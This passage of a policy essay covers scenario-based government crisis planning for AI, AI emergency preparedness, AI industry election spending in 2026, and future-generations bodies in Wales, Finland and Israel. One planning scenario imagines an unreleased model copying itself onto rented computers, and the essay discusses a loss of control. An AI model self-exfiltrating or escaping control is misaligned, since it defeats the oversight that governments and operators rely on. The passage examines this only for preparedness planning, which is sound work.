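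Britain's current risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. The probability limit wouldn't exclude an AI catastrophe if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, because their lower estimate, a 0.08% chance by 2030, is roughly 1 in 5,000 a year. The two-year limit is more of a problem for a technology that changes this fast. Mengesha and colleagues add that Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that worsens slowly, rather than one that could cause a sudden emergency.

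Their alternative is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises:

1. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, including unlikely ones. One example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers.
2. They list the government's possible actions, such as cutting off computing power or warning allies.
3. For each pairing, they judge whether the action would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything else could replace it, and how much harm it would do.
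4. They put first the actions that help in many scenarios, or that offer cheap protection against the worst ones.

A plan for the escaped model would have to specify who would notice it, which agency would take charge, and what law would let officials order a cloud company to switch the model off. Planners can answer these questions without knowing how likely the escape is.

In a trial of the method, nearly every action the researchers rated needed preparation. They thought existing agencies could improvise more of the response to an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack than to a loss of control. A loss of control could require as many as 12 of the 13 actions at once, and missing one might make the others useless.

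Coordination between institutions came near the top of almost every ranking because it helped in many scenarios. But when the researchers counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis, coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios and restricting a model's use in 32%. A government that appoints a lead agency and holds regular meetings has made an easy start, but it may still lack the power it needs most, which is to restrict a model's use.

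These figures only illustrate the method. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible actions themselves, gave each at most two ratings, and assumed a generally competent government. Their argument about influenza is stronger than their rankings because it rests on actual events.

Some of the practical steps have been available for years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended an AI emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people who can understand the warnings they receive, regular interviews with company employees, government auditors inside the companies, and drills. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees want to warn the government about a dangerous system but don't know whom to contact. SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but the government still needs competent staff to take their calls.

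Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity. For example, officials could also use a hotline during an ordinary attack on a power grid. Whittlestone recommends crisis planning for this reason, and suggests preparing regulations while political interest is low so that they are ready when it returns. The main obstacle, as with flood prevention, is that voters are unlikely to notice a successful drill.

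### What AI money bought in 2026

The AI industry organised for the 2026 elections, which fits Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), had $100 million. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its largest donors. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on elections in the states, where some of the strictest AI bills had begun.

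The industry wasn't united, however. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the largest AI firms, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Olson's theory works best when all the firms want the same thing, so it fits this case less well.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. The group spent more than $8 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. The race is poor evidence of how much campaign spending can sway an election, because Bores faced several well-known rivals and the attacks also made him much better known. The spending may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators that they could face similar attacks if they wrote an AI law, though nobody can count the bills they decided not to write.

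Supporters of safeguards used money in the same way. In March, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly survived a primary challenge after a group funded by Anthropic spent more than $1 million supporting her. In such a close race, almost anything could have decided the result, including money from groups with no interest in AI.

Donations may also buy access. The Lever, an investigative outlet, found in a review published by Truthout that all five leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission had received unusually large support from super PACs, executives and investors linked to AI. Leading the Future endorsed one of them, Josh Gottheimer, even though he had no primary opponent. But Lieu, another of the five, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and four of the five joined the safety caucus. The money evidently didn't keep them away from AI safety, although it may have influenced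 which safeguards they prefer.

AI companies hoped to repeat the success of cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. He lost, and the next year Congress passed a law that the cryptocurrency companies wanted. AI companies had achieved less by December 2026. Illinois had passed its law, Congress had not overridden any state's rules, voters had elected more candidates who favoured regulation, and Brown had been elected to the Senate again.

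AI companies seem to have achieved more by lobbying over the contents of bills. They opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the RAISE Act became much weaker before Hochul signed it. Both governors may have had doubts of their own, so lobbying may not fully explain these outcomes. Still, it is far easier for a company to explain to a governor why a clause is unworkable than to persuade the public to like AI. Voters rarely follow arguments over clauses, so well-informed lobbyists face few opponents.

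Campaigners who want a halt have started to spend more too. AP reports that in early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

### Bodies that represent future generations

Some countries have tried to counter elected politicians' focus on the short term by giving someone the job of thinking about the future. Wales has gone further than most with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to advise them and review their work. A public body must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations, but it can reject them if it gives reasons.

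Supporters' best example is the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a new stretch of the M4 around Newport, which would have cost more than £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. The commissioner had opposed the road, though a planning inspector had recommended building it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and the environmental damage. He might have reached the same decision without a commissioner, but the Act probably made it easier to defend.

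Wales's public auditor, however, found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the Act inconsistently. A judge also refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, because its duties were too general to enforce in that way. The Act has changed how officials prepare and explain decisions, but it is hard to find a large risk that it has reduced.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term trends and reply to a report on the future that each government must produce. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, political scientists at Tampere University, found that the committee had encouraged politicians to look further ahead but had little direct influence on legislation. Some members later held high office, including Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it before he became prime minister, so the committee may have influence that is hard to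 trace.

Finland is well prepared for emergencies mainly for other reasons. It has a long border with Russia and memories of wartime shortages, and a separate agency keeps stocks of fuel, grain and medical supplies. When COVID-19 arrived, Finland could draw on a stockpile of masks while other countries were competing to buy them, though some of the masks had expired. The agency had its own funding and a specific duty, and neither the Welsh commissioner nor the Finnish committee can give another body either of these.

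Lawmakers may be more likely to abolish such a body if it has more power. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information from the government and ask for time to comment on a bill before lawmakers voted. Members of parliament came to resent the cost and the interference, and they closed the office when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006.
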